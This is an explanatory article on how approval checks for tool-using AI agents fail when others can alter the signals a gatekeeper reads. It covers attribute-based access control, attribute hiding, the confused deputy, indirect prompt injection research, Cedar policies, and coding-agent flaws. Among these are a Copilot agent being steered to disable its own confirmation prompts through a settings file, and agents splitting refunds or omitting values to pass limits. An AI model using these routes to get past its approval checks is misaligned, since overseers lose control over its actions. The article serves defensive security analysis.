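# How approval checks on AI agents fail when others can change the information they rely on

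## How a gatekeeper decides, and who can change what it reads

In an approval check, a gatekeeper decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending money, running a command or deleting a file. The gatekeeper may be a policy engine (software that applies written rules to a request and returns allow or deny), a reviewer model (a second language model that approves or blocks what the first one proposes) or a person who clicks approve or deny. Each kind of gatekeeper bases its decision on signals, which are pieces of information such as a customer's account status, a label on a tool, a configuration setting or a sentence in a chat.

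A check can fail because the rule is bad or because the software that applies it has a bug. It can also fail when the rule and the software are both sound, if someone changed a signal before the gatekeeper read it. This kind of failure is hard to notice afterwards because the log shows a satisfied rule and a permitted action.

### Agents, tool calls and the need for approval

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model (LLM) that can act on outside systems through tools. Its running example is a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The agent searches a recipe database, shows the user the options, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. At every step, the model receives the original request, the record of earlier actions and results, and any stored memory,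 and uses them to produce the next action.

The model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and gives values for its arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host program gives the model definitions of the available tools, the model writes a call, and the host executes it and returns the result to the model. An approval check happens after the model writes the call and before the host executes it.

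People don't want to approve every order lookup, so designers usually reserve approval for calls whose effects are harmful or hard to reverse. Siu and colleagues explain that a fixed list of forbidden actions can't do this, because the same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. Deleting a certain file is routine cleanup when the user wants the space back, but sabotage when the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The call is identical in both cases, so a gatekeeper can only tell them apart by consulting other information, all of which somebody wrote.

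### One decision, step by step

Access rules that depend on context are older than AI agents. One example is attribute-based access control (ABAC). The usual reference, the *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies a request by comparing a policy with the attributes of the requester, the attributes of the thing requested, and conditions such as the time or place. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: cardiology". With the older method of access lists, a file's owner had to name every permitted person in advance. ABAC lets the owner share a file with people the owner has never heard of, provided that someone has given those people the right attributes.

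Take an online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. The shop's policy permits a refund if the amount is under $500, the customer's account has the flag "verified", and the support ticket has the status "approved". A complaint comes in about a $480 coffee machine, and the agent emits a refund call. The standards body OASIS publishes a policy language called XACML, and its data-flow model gives the path that such a request follows. Shortened a little, and with the shop filled in, it runs like this:

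1. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call. In the shop this is a piece of code in front of the payment service, and no refund can get round it.
2. The enforcement point hands the request to a context handler, which puts it into a standard form. The request may bring some attributes with it, here the order number and the amount.
3. The policy decision point, which holds the rules, receives the request and asks for the attributes it still lacks: the verification flag and the ticket status.
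4. The context handler fetches them from policy information points. The shop has two, the customer database and the helpdesk system.
5. The decision point evaluates the rule. The amount is below 500, the flag is true, the status is "approved", and the result is "Permit".
6. The enforcement point lets the call through to the payment service.

XACML has other results besides "Permit" and "Deny". A rule whose condition turns out false yields "NotApplicable", and an error during evaluation yields "Indeterminate". In the OASIS model the enforcement point opens only for a permission and denies access otherwise. Security engineers call the general habit failing closed: to deny the action when a required signal is missing or nobody can verify it. (It is less of a safeguard than it looks where the requester can choose which attributes to reveal, a problem known as attribute hiding.)

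The decision point receives only three values, and none of the six steps establishes that they are true. The designers of these systems knew this. XACML lets a policy specify who must have issued an attribute, but makes that optional. NIST notes that an ABAC system assumes that attributes "are issued appropriately" and so depends in part on whoever issues them. It recommends a formal model of whom the organisation trusts for what. It also describes using a digital signature to tie an object to its attributes so that later tampering can be detected. In the organisations NIST had in mind, the issuers were mostly departments, with the security office vouching for clearances and human resources for names, so employees could not simply give themselves a better clearance.

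### The refund rule and its signals

The shop is less tidy. Its policy mentions three signals, and a careful reviewer would look at two more.

| Signal | Where the shop stores it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | In the tool call itself | The agent, which fills in the argument |
| "Verified" flag | Customer database | The identity-check service, and staff who override it; the customer supplies the documents |
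| Ticket status | Helpdesk system | Supervisors, and the agent, which updates tickets all day |
| Ticket messages | Helpdesk system | The customer, staff, the agent, and anyone whose email ends up in the thread |
| Original order total | Payments database | The checkout system, at the time of purchase |

Now suppose the coffee machine works, but the customer wants a refund while keeping the machine. The customer writes on the ticket that a supervisor agreed to the refund by phone, which is false. The agent has permission to change ticket statuses, because most of its work is closing and re-routing tickets, and it sets the status to "approved" to match the message. Then it emits the refund call. The enforcement point intercepts the call, the information points return exactly what their databases hold, and the decision point finds all three conditions true, so the refund is paid even though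 no part of the system has malfunctioned.

It helps to write the rule down. Let *a* be the amount in the call, *v* the stored flag and *t* the stored status. The decision point computes

Permit = (*a* < 500) ∧ *v* ∧ *t*.

The manager who wrote the policy cared whether the customer really is the account holder (call this *V*) and whether a supervisor really agreed (*T*). A correct policy engine guarantees that the answer follows from *v* and *t*. The answer is sure to be the one the manager wanted only if *v* = *V* and *t* = *T*, and no part of the architecture is responsible for keeping those pairs equal. In the example, *t* is true and *T* is false. Replacing the policy engine with a person or a reviewer model doesn't help much by itself if the replacement reads the same ticket and trusts its status without checking.

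An agent can also get around a limit on the refund amount by splitting the refund. If it wants to refund a $900 order, for good reasons or bad, it can make two calls of $450, and each one passes. Every signal is accurate, but the agent chooses how to divide the refund, and the rule checks each call separately. A rule that added earlier refunds on the same order to the current one, using a record the agent cannot edit, would catch this. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such accumulated effects among the main gaps in current authorization systems for agents.

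### The agent, the outsider and the counterparty

Several people and programs appear in the right-hand column of the table. For the purposes of security they fall into three groups.

The agent writes some signals directly. It fills in the arguments of its own calls, and it often has write access to records the gatekeeper will later consult, because its ordinary work requires that access. It can mislead the gatekeeper without intending to. The agent in the example made an honest mistake, which affected the gatekeeper in the same way a forged approval would have.

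An outsider has no part in the transaction and no account on the shop's systems, but can leave text where the agent will read it, such as in a product review or on a web page. Because the outsider cannot change the ticket status directly, they can affect the approval only by influencing the agent, which can change the status, or by influencing the gatekeeper, if it is a language model that reads the same text.

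The counterparty is the other side of the interaction. Here it is the customer, but in other settings it can be a merchant, a tool supplier or the sender of an invoice. Unlike an outsider, a counterparty has a legitimate way to supply information. The shop cannot discard what customers write, because a customer's complaint is usually its only evidence that a machine is broken. The counterparty also gains directly from a wrong answer, so it always has a reason to slant its account, even if it would never think of itself as an attacker.

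This grouping differs from a more common one, in which Siu and colleagues divide an agent's information sources into authenticated ones (logged-in users, system processes) and unauthenticated ones (web pages, external files). Their division works well for the cooking assistant, because the logged-in user is also the person whose money the agent spends. At the refund desk, the logged-in user is the customer, but the money belongs to the shop. Their framework treats an authorized user's attempt to override the operator's instructions as a separate attack, called direct prompt injection. But a customer who lies about a phone call can do so without overriding any instructions, by giving a false fact through the proper channel to an agent whose job is to record facts from customers.

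The three groups also need different fixes. If the shop removes the agent's permission to set the status to "approved", it closes that route for everyone, because the outsider and the customer could change the status only through the agent. But restricting the agent doesn't stop a customer from changing the verification flag by submitting a forged document to the identity-check service.

### Planted text and the confused deputy

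The outsider's method is called indirect prompt injection. It involves planting text in material that an agent reads in order to steer what the agent does. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the vulnerability to how LLM applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. A conventional program keeps commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of words, so a sentence in a web page can have the same effect on it as a sentence from the user. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns against expecting a permanent fix.

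Instructions inside a document can be legitimate, and an agent that refused every request in an email would be useless for handling email. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect prompt injection only if the agent followed an instruction from a source without the authority to give it and the resulting action did not serve the user's task. This definition is more exact than the older one, which counted any prompt inside a data input, but it is harder to apply. It requires working out which words caused the action and where they came from, and Siu and colleagues present these as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate.

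Security researchers knew about this pattern long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage records in a billing file that it had permission to write to and ordinary users did not. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe what happens when a user chooses the billing file. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file. The check succeeds because the compiler has permission, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

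A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The compiler at Tymshare had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system it belonged to, and the access check could not distinguish which one a given write relied on. Tymshare did have a gatekeeper, and it applied its rule correctly.

The refund agent is in the compiler's position because it can issue refunds and the customer cannot. The shop let it edit tickets for housekeeping, but that permission also lets it approve refunds, much as the compiler's permission to keep accounts also let it destroy them. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the human user's authority. They conclude that, at the moment of the call, the gatekeeper needs a record of who delegated authority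 to whom and a record of where the information behind the action came from. A classical policy engine has something like the first and seldom much of the second.

### How researchers test for it, and how common it is

Many studies of these attacks use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks to carry out with tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. An attacker controls part of the data that the tools return. In one banking task, for instance, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker plants text in that file to make the agent transfer money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with attacks yields 629 security tests. The scoring code checks the state of the simulated systems afterwards and reports separately how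 often the agent finished the user's task and how often the attacker succeeded. The separate scores reveal when a defence stops attacks only by blocking the user's tasks as well. Because the user in AgentDojo is always honest, the results measure attacks by outsiders and provide little evidence about how an agent handles a customer who lies.

*AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point's research arm, offers some evidence of how often agents meet planted text in live traffic, which a benchmark cannot show. It found that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything the company observed in May, while detections of short payloads stayed roughly level. Long payloads are a rough sign of planted text, because planted instructions usually arrive inside a whole web page or document, while attackers who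 type at a chatbot tend to be brief. Some long payloads will still have come from users themselves. The figure is a median detection rate from a vendor's own product, and it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Planted instructions are far rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The search would have missed instructions worded differently, so the true number is higher. Many of the instructions were meant to confuse, detect or turn away automated visitors. Google ran a similar sweep and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and amateur experiments, though the category it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The instructions also usually failed. In 5,200 trials with 13 models,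 Khodayari and colleagues found that compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The models in those trials were summarising pages, which is a milder test than letting them spend money.

The site's own operator was responsible for 80.6% of the planted instructions, people who supplied content such as job postings for 17.6%, and users who left comments and the like for only 1.8%. This matters for gatekeeper design because an agent that shops, books or applies for jobs on a website is dealing with the operator or with the person who posted the listing. The planted text therefore comes mostly from the kinds of people the agent does business with, rather than from the passing stranger in the comments who is popularly pictured as the attacker. The proportions depend on the unit, since one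 operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Counted by site, user posts account for 81 of the 285 affected hosts, which is more than a quarter.

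## Access rules that depend on attributes the requester can withhold or change

At the refund desk, the decision point received a false value. A requester can also mislead a decision point by withholding an attribute, even if every value it receives is true. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, called this an attribute-hiding attack and believed they were the first to identify it. PTaCL is a formal language for writing ABAC policies, and its precise evaluation rules let them prove when hiding an attribute can or cannot help a requester.

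### A second employer left out of the request

Their example is a conflict-of-interest rule. Company A keeps confidential files. Someone who works for A may read them, unless she also works for B, A's direct competitor. Files that are not confidential are open to everyone. A request in PTaCL is a set of name-value pairs, and the same name can occur more than once, since a person can have two employers. Crampton and Morisset consider four requests:

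| Request | Attributes in it | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | employer: A; confidential: true | Allow |
| r2 | employer: A; employer: B; confidential: true | Deny |
| r3 | confidential: false | Allow |
| r4 | confidential: true | Anything except allow |

The employee who sends r2 works for both companies. If she can leave (employer, B) out of her request, it becomes r1, which the policy allows. Any policy that allows r1 and denies r2 will make this mistake, because her shortened request is identical to that of a colleague who works only for A.

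Whether a requester can hide an attribute, such as a second job, depends on how attributes reach the decision point. If the system fetches them from an authoritative source, she has to interfere with that source or hope it has no record of the job. If they arrive with the request, she may only need to leave that one out. *Guaranteeing Anonymity in Attribute-Based Authorization* (Lanus, Colbourn and Ahn, 2023) describes applications that let users decide which attributes to present. This is meant to protect privacy, but it also lets users withhold attributes that would count against them.

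### Match, no match and missing

The employee could also omit both employers, which leaves r4. If the policy language can represent a missing attribute, this omission is easier to catch, because r4 visibly lacks an employer.

PTaCL gives each rule a target, which is the condition under which the rule applies. A simple target such as (employer, B) has three possible results:

- 1, a match: the request contains that pair.
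- 0, no match: the request names an employer, but B is not among the values.
- ⊥, missing: the request names no employer at all.

So the target gives 1 on r2, 0 on r1 and ⊥ on r4.

Suppose the language had only two results, "match" and "no match", and counted a missing attribute as "no match". Suppose also that the company's rule for confidential files were simply "allow, but deny if (employer, B) matches". The denial would not apply to r4, so a requester who disclosed nothing would get access, while one who disclosed both jobs would be denied.

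PTaCL works through both possibilities instead. For a rule with target *t* and body *p*, and a request *q*, the evaluation is:

- if *t* gives 1, the result of evaluating *p* on *q*;
- if *t* gives 0, the set {not applicable};
- if *t* gives ⊥, the set {not applicable} together with whatever *p* would have returned.

The denial may or may not apply to r4, so the simplified policy returns the set {allow, deny}. Crampton and Morisset recommend resolving such a set conservatively, by allowing the request only if the set contains "allow" and nothing else, which means r4 is denied.

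PTaCL also guards against withheld attributes when it combines conditions. If a target requires two attributes, and a request has a non-matching value for one and omits the other, PTaCL returns ⊥ rather than false. Otherwise, a requester could use the non-matching attribute to hide the absence of a mandatory one. A policy author who accepts the absence can mark a target as optional with the operator *opt*, which turns ⊥ into 0.

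XACML and some earlier academic work also allowed for conditions that the system could not evaluate. According to Crampton and Morisset, those earlier methods were designed on the assumption that the cause was faulty hardware, software or networking, and they tried to reach a decision anyway. This is reasonable for accidental failures but far too permissive if the requester can cause a failure on purpose.

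### What monotonicity guarantees

A target is monotonic if removing attributes from a request can change its result to ⊥ but can never change a match into a non-match, or the reverse. Write *q′* ⊆ *q* for a request *q′* that someone obtained by leaving things out of *q*, and ⟦*p*⟧(*q*) for the set of decisions that policy *p* returns on *q*. Crampton and Morisset prove that if every target in *p* is monotonic, then

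⟦*p*⟧(*q*) ⊆ ⟦*p*⟧(*q′*).

Removing attributes from a request can add possible decisions but never remove any. Under the conservative choice, the policy allows the shortened request only if ⟦*p*⟧(*q′*) is {allow}. The set for the full request is a nonempty subset of this set, so it is also {allow}. This guarantees that a requester cannot get an approval by hiding an attribute if the full request would not have been approved.

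Even the simple target (employer, B) is not monotonic. It evaluates to 1 on r2 but to 0 on r1, which is r2 with one pair removed. Crampton and Morisset call this result "somewhat unexpected". To recover the guarantee, they assume that the source of attributes returns either every value of an attribute or none. The employee can then shrink r2 to r4 but not to r1, and r4 fails. They concede that the assumption may not hold where an organisation has little control over its attribute servers, and that partial hiding is hard to detect in practice.

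For those settings they offer a weaker property. They order the results ⊥ < 0 < 1 and call a target weakly monotonic if removing attributes never raises its result. Every simple target is weakly monotonic. A further theorem covers policies built from such targets with two operators, a form of conjunction and "deny by default" (which turns "not applicable" into a denial). If such a policy allows a partial request, it would also have allowed the full one.

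This limits what such policies can express. The standard XACML ways of combining rules, including "deny overrides", also need negation, so they fall outside the theorem. A better proof would not help, because the employer rule denies people access because of an extra fact about them, and anyone to whom that fact applies gains by withholding it. A company that cannot rely on its attribute source would have to reverse the rule and require positive evidence, such as a statement from its compliance office that the employee has no competing job, which she would gain nothing by withholding.

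### Searching for counterexamples and proofs

Few policy authors will check monotonicity by hand. In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) built ATRAP, a tool that tests a PTaCL policy directly. They call a policy resistant if, whenever it allows a request, it also allows every request that contains the original one and adds to it.

Their example is an organisation sponsored by Austria and France, where nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For an Austrian's document, a policy could deny Austrians and allow everyone else, or allow the French and deny everyone else. Under the first policy, a reviewer with both nationalities gets access only if she hides her Austrian one. Under the second, she gets access whether or not she hides it, so only the second policy is resistant.

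But the resistant policy gets this result by admitting a reviewer who discloses the conflict that the rule exists to prevent. Resistance guarantees only that hiding information does not help the requester, so a resistant policy can still give the wrong answer to people who hide nothing.

Checking every pair of requests is infeasible, because the 193 member states of the United Nations alone give 2¹⁹³ possible sets of nationalities. ATRAP reduces the number of comparisons in two ways. First, it replaces all values that the policy doesn't mention with one stand-in, since a policy that mentions only Austria treats French, German and British nationals alike. That leaves four requests for the policy against Austrians: no nationality, Austrian, other, and both Austrian and other. Second, it compares each request only with the versions that have one attribute-value pair removed. This is enough because,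 if hiding several pairs turns a denial into an approval, removing them one at a time must also do so at some step. If *k* is the number of attribute-value pairs that the policy mentions plus the number of attributes, the bound on comparisons falls from 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ × *k*, which is still exponential but manageable for small policies.

Maude, a term-rewriting system, carries out the search. For the policy against Austrians, it returns a counterexample in which the policy allows the request with only the stand-in nationality but denies it when Austrian is added.

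When the search finds nothing, ATRAP tries to prove that the policy is resistant using a stock of rules, such as that a policy which can never return "allow" is resistant, or that the conjunction of two resistant policies is resistant. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the result. If ATRAP fails to find a proof, the policy may or may not be resistant. In one experiment, 252 of 300 randomly generated policies were resistant. In a separate series, ATRAP found proofs for all 957 resistant policies of the smallest size, but for only 503 of 861 (58%) at the largest size reported. Griesmayer and Morisset warn that random policies need not resemble real ones, so the results don't show that one in six live policies is open to attribute hiding.

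The theorems and the tool cover only requesters who withhold attributes. They don't cover a reviewer who replaces her Austrian nationality with a false French one. A resistant policy never withdraws access when a request gains an attribute, so a person who can invent attributes can add as many as she likes without losing access.

### False attributes and the people who issue them

A defence against invented attributes has to consider where they come from. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) note in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, a NIST guide for US federal agencies, that a wrong value does the same damage whether it arose "through complacency, error, delay, or malice".

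One remedy is to store information about each attribute next to its value, such as who issued it, how it was checked and when it last changed. NIST's general guide to attribute-based access control calls this information metaattributes and notes that a system may use it in access decisions. Hu and colleagues give an illustrative scale with three levels of confidence. The lowest level covers self-reported values and values from third-party public sources. The middle level covers values that somebody has verified or that arrive from an authenticated source. The highest level covers values from the original source or from an authenticated source under a service agreement. In one example, a record for "Joe Smith" from the federal jobs site USAJOBS.gov gets the lowest level because he reported it himself. That record would be enough for a request for public information but not for access to a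 sensitive system.

A value with a high rating can still be false. Hu and colleagues separate the authority of a source from the truth of what it supplies. They give the example of a credit score, where one can be sure which agency produced the score and still disagree with it. A high rating does narrow the list of people who could have entered a false value.

Both NIST guides also say that requesters must not control the attributes that decide their own requests. This rule covers attributes of the requester and of the thing requested, which are easier to overlook. Staff routinely title, tag and refile documents, and NIST notes that such information often comes from processes unrelated to security. An employee who may not open "restricted" files, but who may relabel a restricted file as "general", can change the access decision without editing her own record. The refund agent that sets its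 own ticket to "approved" breaks the same rule.

Balogun and Takabi (2023), in *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control*, consider an insider who gets past attribute-based access rules. They assume that most attribute sources lie outside the organisation's control, and that the insider may forge an attribute, assign one to someone who should not have it, or alter the rules themselves. As a defence, their system keeps changing the rules. It searches access requests for attributes that usually accompany the ones a rule requires, and adds them to the rule. An insider who learns that "department: finance" opens the ledger and forges it might then lack the office location that finance staff normally have, which the rule now also requires. The system also shows decoy attributes to users it has refused and watches for anyone who tries them.

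Balogun and Takabi report that the rewritten rules did not affect usability. However, the scheme relies on insiders not knowing the current rules. This assumption is doubtful because, as Balogun and Takabi say themselves, insiders have the advantage of knowing how the organisation controls access. A genuine finance employee with an unusual office might also have trouble getting access.

### Attributes that go out of date

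An attribute can become false without anyone lying. An employee moves from finance to sales on Monday, and on Tuesday she can still open the ledger because the gatekeeper is using a saved copy of her record. NIST's general guide lets a system fetch attributes before a request arrives or cache them to avoid delay. Hu and colleagues want the cache to hold a recent set of attributes in case an emergency cuts off the authoritative source. They also want organisations to consider how often the system updates each value, and the aim of keeping values current conflicts with the aim of keeping access available in an emergency. A gatekeeper that always denied access without a fresh value would have no use for an emergency cache, but some organisations cannot accept locking everyone out during a network failure.

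Attributes can also change while a decision is being made. Hu and colleagues recommend that administrators not update attributes during an authorization, and that new values become available once the enforcement point has finished. This prevents a single decision from mixing old and new values, but it also means that a revocation that arrives slightly late does not stop the action already under way. The delay is usually too short to matter when a person opens a file. An agent, however, may work for hours under a single sign-in, and the age of its attributes then depends largely on how long ago it signed in.

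### Identity claims that the user can edit

After a user signs in, an identity provider typically issues a token, a signed statement about the user made up of items called claims. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a chat application for employees in which a small program runs during sign-in, gets the user's department and adds it to the tokens. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's service for running agents, uses the access token to make authorization decisions.

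The department in the token is a copy that does not change until the user obtains a new token. The signature shows that the provider issued the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not where the provider got the value. If the department comes from a personnel record, the claim is as reliable as that record. If it comes from a profile page that the employee can edit, she can type "finance", sign in again and receive a signed token that repeats what she typed. On Hu and colleagues' scale, that value is still self-reported, even though it now arrives from an authenticated source.

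Email addresses have the same weakness when an application uses the address in a token to decide whose account to open, and the provider lets users enter an address without proving it is theirs. It is safer to identify users by an identifier that the provider assigns and they cannot edit, and to take permissions from records that someone else maintains.

### Cedar policies in front of an agent's tools

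AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that designers should treat a language model as an untrusted actor and put access checks outside it, because the model can invent harmful actions with complete confidence and planted text can steer it. Restrictions in the model's instructions are weak for the same reasons, but a check on its tool calls can work regardless of what the model is trying to do.

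In AgentCore, the checkpoint is a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. The gateway denies every call that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit". When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny, which keeps them hidden from the model.

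AWS's *Policy Overview* traces one refund through the system. The gateway receives a token and a tool call. The token carries the subject "user-123", the username "refund-agent" and the role "admin". The tool call, which the model wrote, names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount of 450. The gateway then assembles a request for Cedar:

1. The subject in the token becomes the principal, Cedar's word for the requester, and the other claims become tags on it.
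2. The name of the tool becomes the action.
3. The gateway itself becomes the resource.
4. The arguments of the call go into a field called *context.input*.

The rule permits the refund if the username tag is "refund-agent" and the amount in *context.input* is below 500. Both conditions hold, so Cedar returns "allow".

AWS acknowledges the difference between the two kinds of input. Another of its sample rules permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the product types include limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from the token, and AWS points out that the model cannot hallucinate or manipulate it. The quantity and the product types "originate from the LLM's tool call". AWS says Cedar restricts these arguments to permitted values, so the policy layer rejects unexpected ones every time.

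### What the model can still misstate

Much of the case for an outside engine is sound. The model cannot rewrite a Cedar rule or get past it by persuasion, and it cannot avoid the rule as long as the tool is reachable only through the gateway. AWS's software can also translate the rules into formulas and prove that a rule permits nothing, or that an edit has loosened the policy. In one example, an author adds a condition that looks like a further restriction, but the analysis finds that the new version permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused.

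Such a proof covers all possible inputs, so it cannot establish whether a particular input is true. It also cannot show whether the rule is what its author intended. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds must be "$500 or less" but implements this as an amount below 500, which rejects a refund of exactly $500.

AWS's *Policy authoring guide* sorts its example policies into those based on who is calling and those based on what the call contains. The second group should be divided further by what the tool does with the value being checked. With a refund limit, the payment service pays the same amount that the rule checks. If the model writes 450 to get under the limit, the customer receives $450, so a false amount gains nothing and the limit works on each call as AWS claims.

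Leaving a value off the list of product types may or may not defeat the rule, depending on how the discount tool uses the list. If the tool discounts the whole order and only the gatekeeper uses the list, a model can get the discount through by leaving out "limited_edition". This is what the employee did when she left out (employer, B). In both examples, the exception depends on one value in a list that the requester supplies. If the tool discounts only the product types in the list, the omission just costs the customer part of the discount. The Cedar rule is the same whichever way the tool works, so an auditor has to read the tool's code to find out how it uses the list.

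AWS's sample rule on late refunds shows this problem more clearly. It forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, but it takes the order date from the arguments the model writes. The real date would be in the shop's payments database, which the rule doesn't check. If the model misreads a customer's message or copies a wrong date from planted text, the rule can let a late refund through.

In the XACML design, a policy information point could have fetched the date. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an AgentCore policy cannot do this, because the call's arguments are the only context that an ordinary rule can use. (If so, a rule cannot read the clock either, which contradicts the example in AWS's own documentation.) The central rule therefore has to rely on the date the model supplies, unless some other component records where the value came from.

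Cedar rules also have to handle missing attributes. AWS's examples check that the token contains a customer tier before checking its value. In a "permit" rule this fails closed, since a customer without a tier gets no permission. One of AWS's "forbid" rules, which blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, uses the same test, so it does not apply when the tier is missing. PTaCL treats an attribute this way only if the policy author has marked it as optional. This does no harm alongside AWS's companion rule, which permits refunds only for Gold customers. But alongside a rule that permitted small refunds for everyone, a customer whose tier had dropped out of the token would get a refund that the "forbid" rule would otherwise have blocked.

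The token's claims can be true and still be irrelevant to the decision. The username in AWS's refund trace is "refund-agent", which seems to be the agent's own account. That claim is true whether the refund follows from an honest complaint, a false one or an instruction in planted text. Even a claim about the customer would establish only who had signed in. The confused deputy at Tymshare also ran for a user whose identity nobody doubted.

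To enforce the 90-day rule, a shop can have the refund tool look up the order date itself. AWS accepts that checks in tool code are more robust than instructions to the model, but objects that they become hard to audit and manage when spread over many services. That objection is fair against keeping every rule in the tools, but weaker against moving only the lookups there and keeping the conditions on token claims, and the limits on values the tool will act on, in the central policy.

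## Settings and risk labels that the agent itself writes

A coding agent edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the developer's computer. In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could turn off its own confirmation prompts by editing a settings file. Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs inside a code editor, instructs its model to mark whether each command needs approval. In both products, the agent could write information that the approval check relied on.

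### A settings file inside the project

Copilot's agent mode runs in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes user confirmation as the primary defence against planted text. The most sensitive tools always required confirmation before running, but the tool for editing files did not. It saved each change to disk before showing the user the "keep" and "undo" buttons, so "keep" did nothing.

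Reviewing an edit after it is saved usually does little harm if the file is ordinary source code. But VS Code reloads its settings as soon as a settings file changes, and one setting turned off all confirmations. A project can have its own settings file, which the agent could edit without confirmation. Planted text could therefore get the agent to turn off confirmations and then run commands without asking anyone.

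GitHub credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with reporting this route and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with a similar flaw. GitHub's own tester changed a different setting, which controls how an outside tool starts, and a program opened on the tester's machine before the tester could review the edit.

Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 12 August 2025 under the public catalogue number CVE-2025-53773. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. NIST's rule that requesters must not control the attributes used to decide their own requests already covered this case. The designers probably thought of the file as part of the project the agent was there to edit, and overlooked that it also held access rules.

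### Why the guard needed extending

The general fix reached the stable version of the editor on 11 September 2025. According to VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now has to ask before editing certain files. By default these include common system folders, files whose names begin with a dot, and anything outside the project. Users can add their own file patterns. The list of patterns is itself a setting, so the approval requirement also has to cover the file that stores it.

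The same release renamed the setting that approves everything and did not carry over old values. Microsoft's reason was that people had switched the setting on without thinking hard about the consequences. The change also cancelled any value an agent had written under the old name.

On 11 November 2025, GitHub published two advisories, both titled *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025). Both concern versions of Copilot Chat in which a manipulated agent could edit sensitive files without the usual check. One fix makes the guard treat newly created files like modified ones. Many projects have no settings file until someone creates one, and a guard that checks only modifications would miss that new file, even though it takes effect just as an edited one does.

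GitHub says it fixed the other flaw by validating the paths that the agent gives to its edit tools. The advisory has no further detail, but the general problem is old. The same file can have several valid paths, so a guard that compares file names with patterns must first determine which file a name refers to.

Microsoft reported a third flaw that month, in VS Code itself, that let an attacker bypass the protection of sensitive files. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) recorded another path-checking flaw in Copilot and VS Code but does not identify the bypassed security feature. GitHub's *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025) explains that Roo Code, a different coding agent, had protected the folder that holds VS Code settings but not workspace files that could also hold them.

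The designers wanted to prevent unapproved changes to the active settings, but they guarded only a list of file names and editing operations that could cause such changes. Any method missing from the list could still be used to change the settings without approval.

VS Code has since moved some permission data out of the project. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot sessions take saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from the user's own settings, not the project's. A project file can no longer add to those approvals, whoever wrote it. An older way of running the agent, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, still supports some approvals stored with the project.

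Users now choose among three permission levels. "Manual", the default, applies the user's approval rules and prompts the user about everything else. "Assisted" has a language model judge each call and prompts the user about any call the model does not approve. "Allow all" runs every call.

The guard on sensitive files still covers only some of the ways to change them. Microsoft warns that the guard does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass it. An agent with a terminal can write a file without the edit tool. VS Code tries to detect file writes in terminal commands, but Microsoft describes automatic approval of these commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A sandbox, which restricts the files and networks that a command can reach, offers stronger protection because it applies even at the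 "Allow all" level. Microsoft still classes it as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

### Cline's approval flag

In Cline, the agent's influence on the gatekeeper is part of the design. Cline documents an Auto Approve feature with one option for running "safe" commands and another that extends this to all commands. It has no fixed list of safe commands. The model decides by marking each command with a flag called *requires_approval*. With only the "safe" option on, the process is:

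1. The model writes a command and sets the flag to true or false.
2. Cline reads the flag.
3. If the flag is false, the command runs at once. If it is true, Cline asks the user.

In Cline's examples, the model commonly treats commands that run a project's tests or list files as safe. Commands that install a package, move a file or delete a folder commonly require approval.

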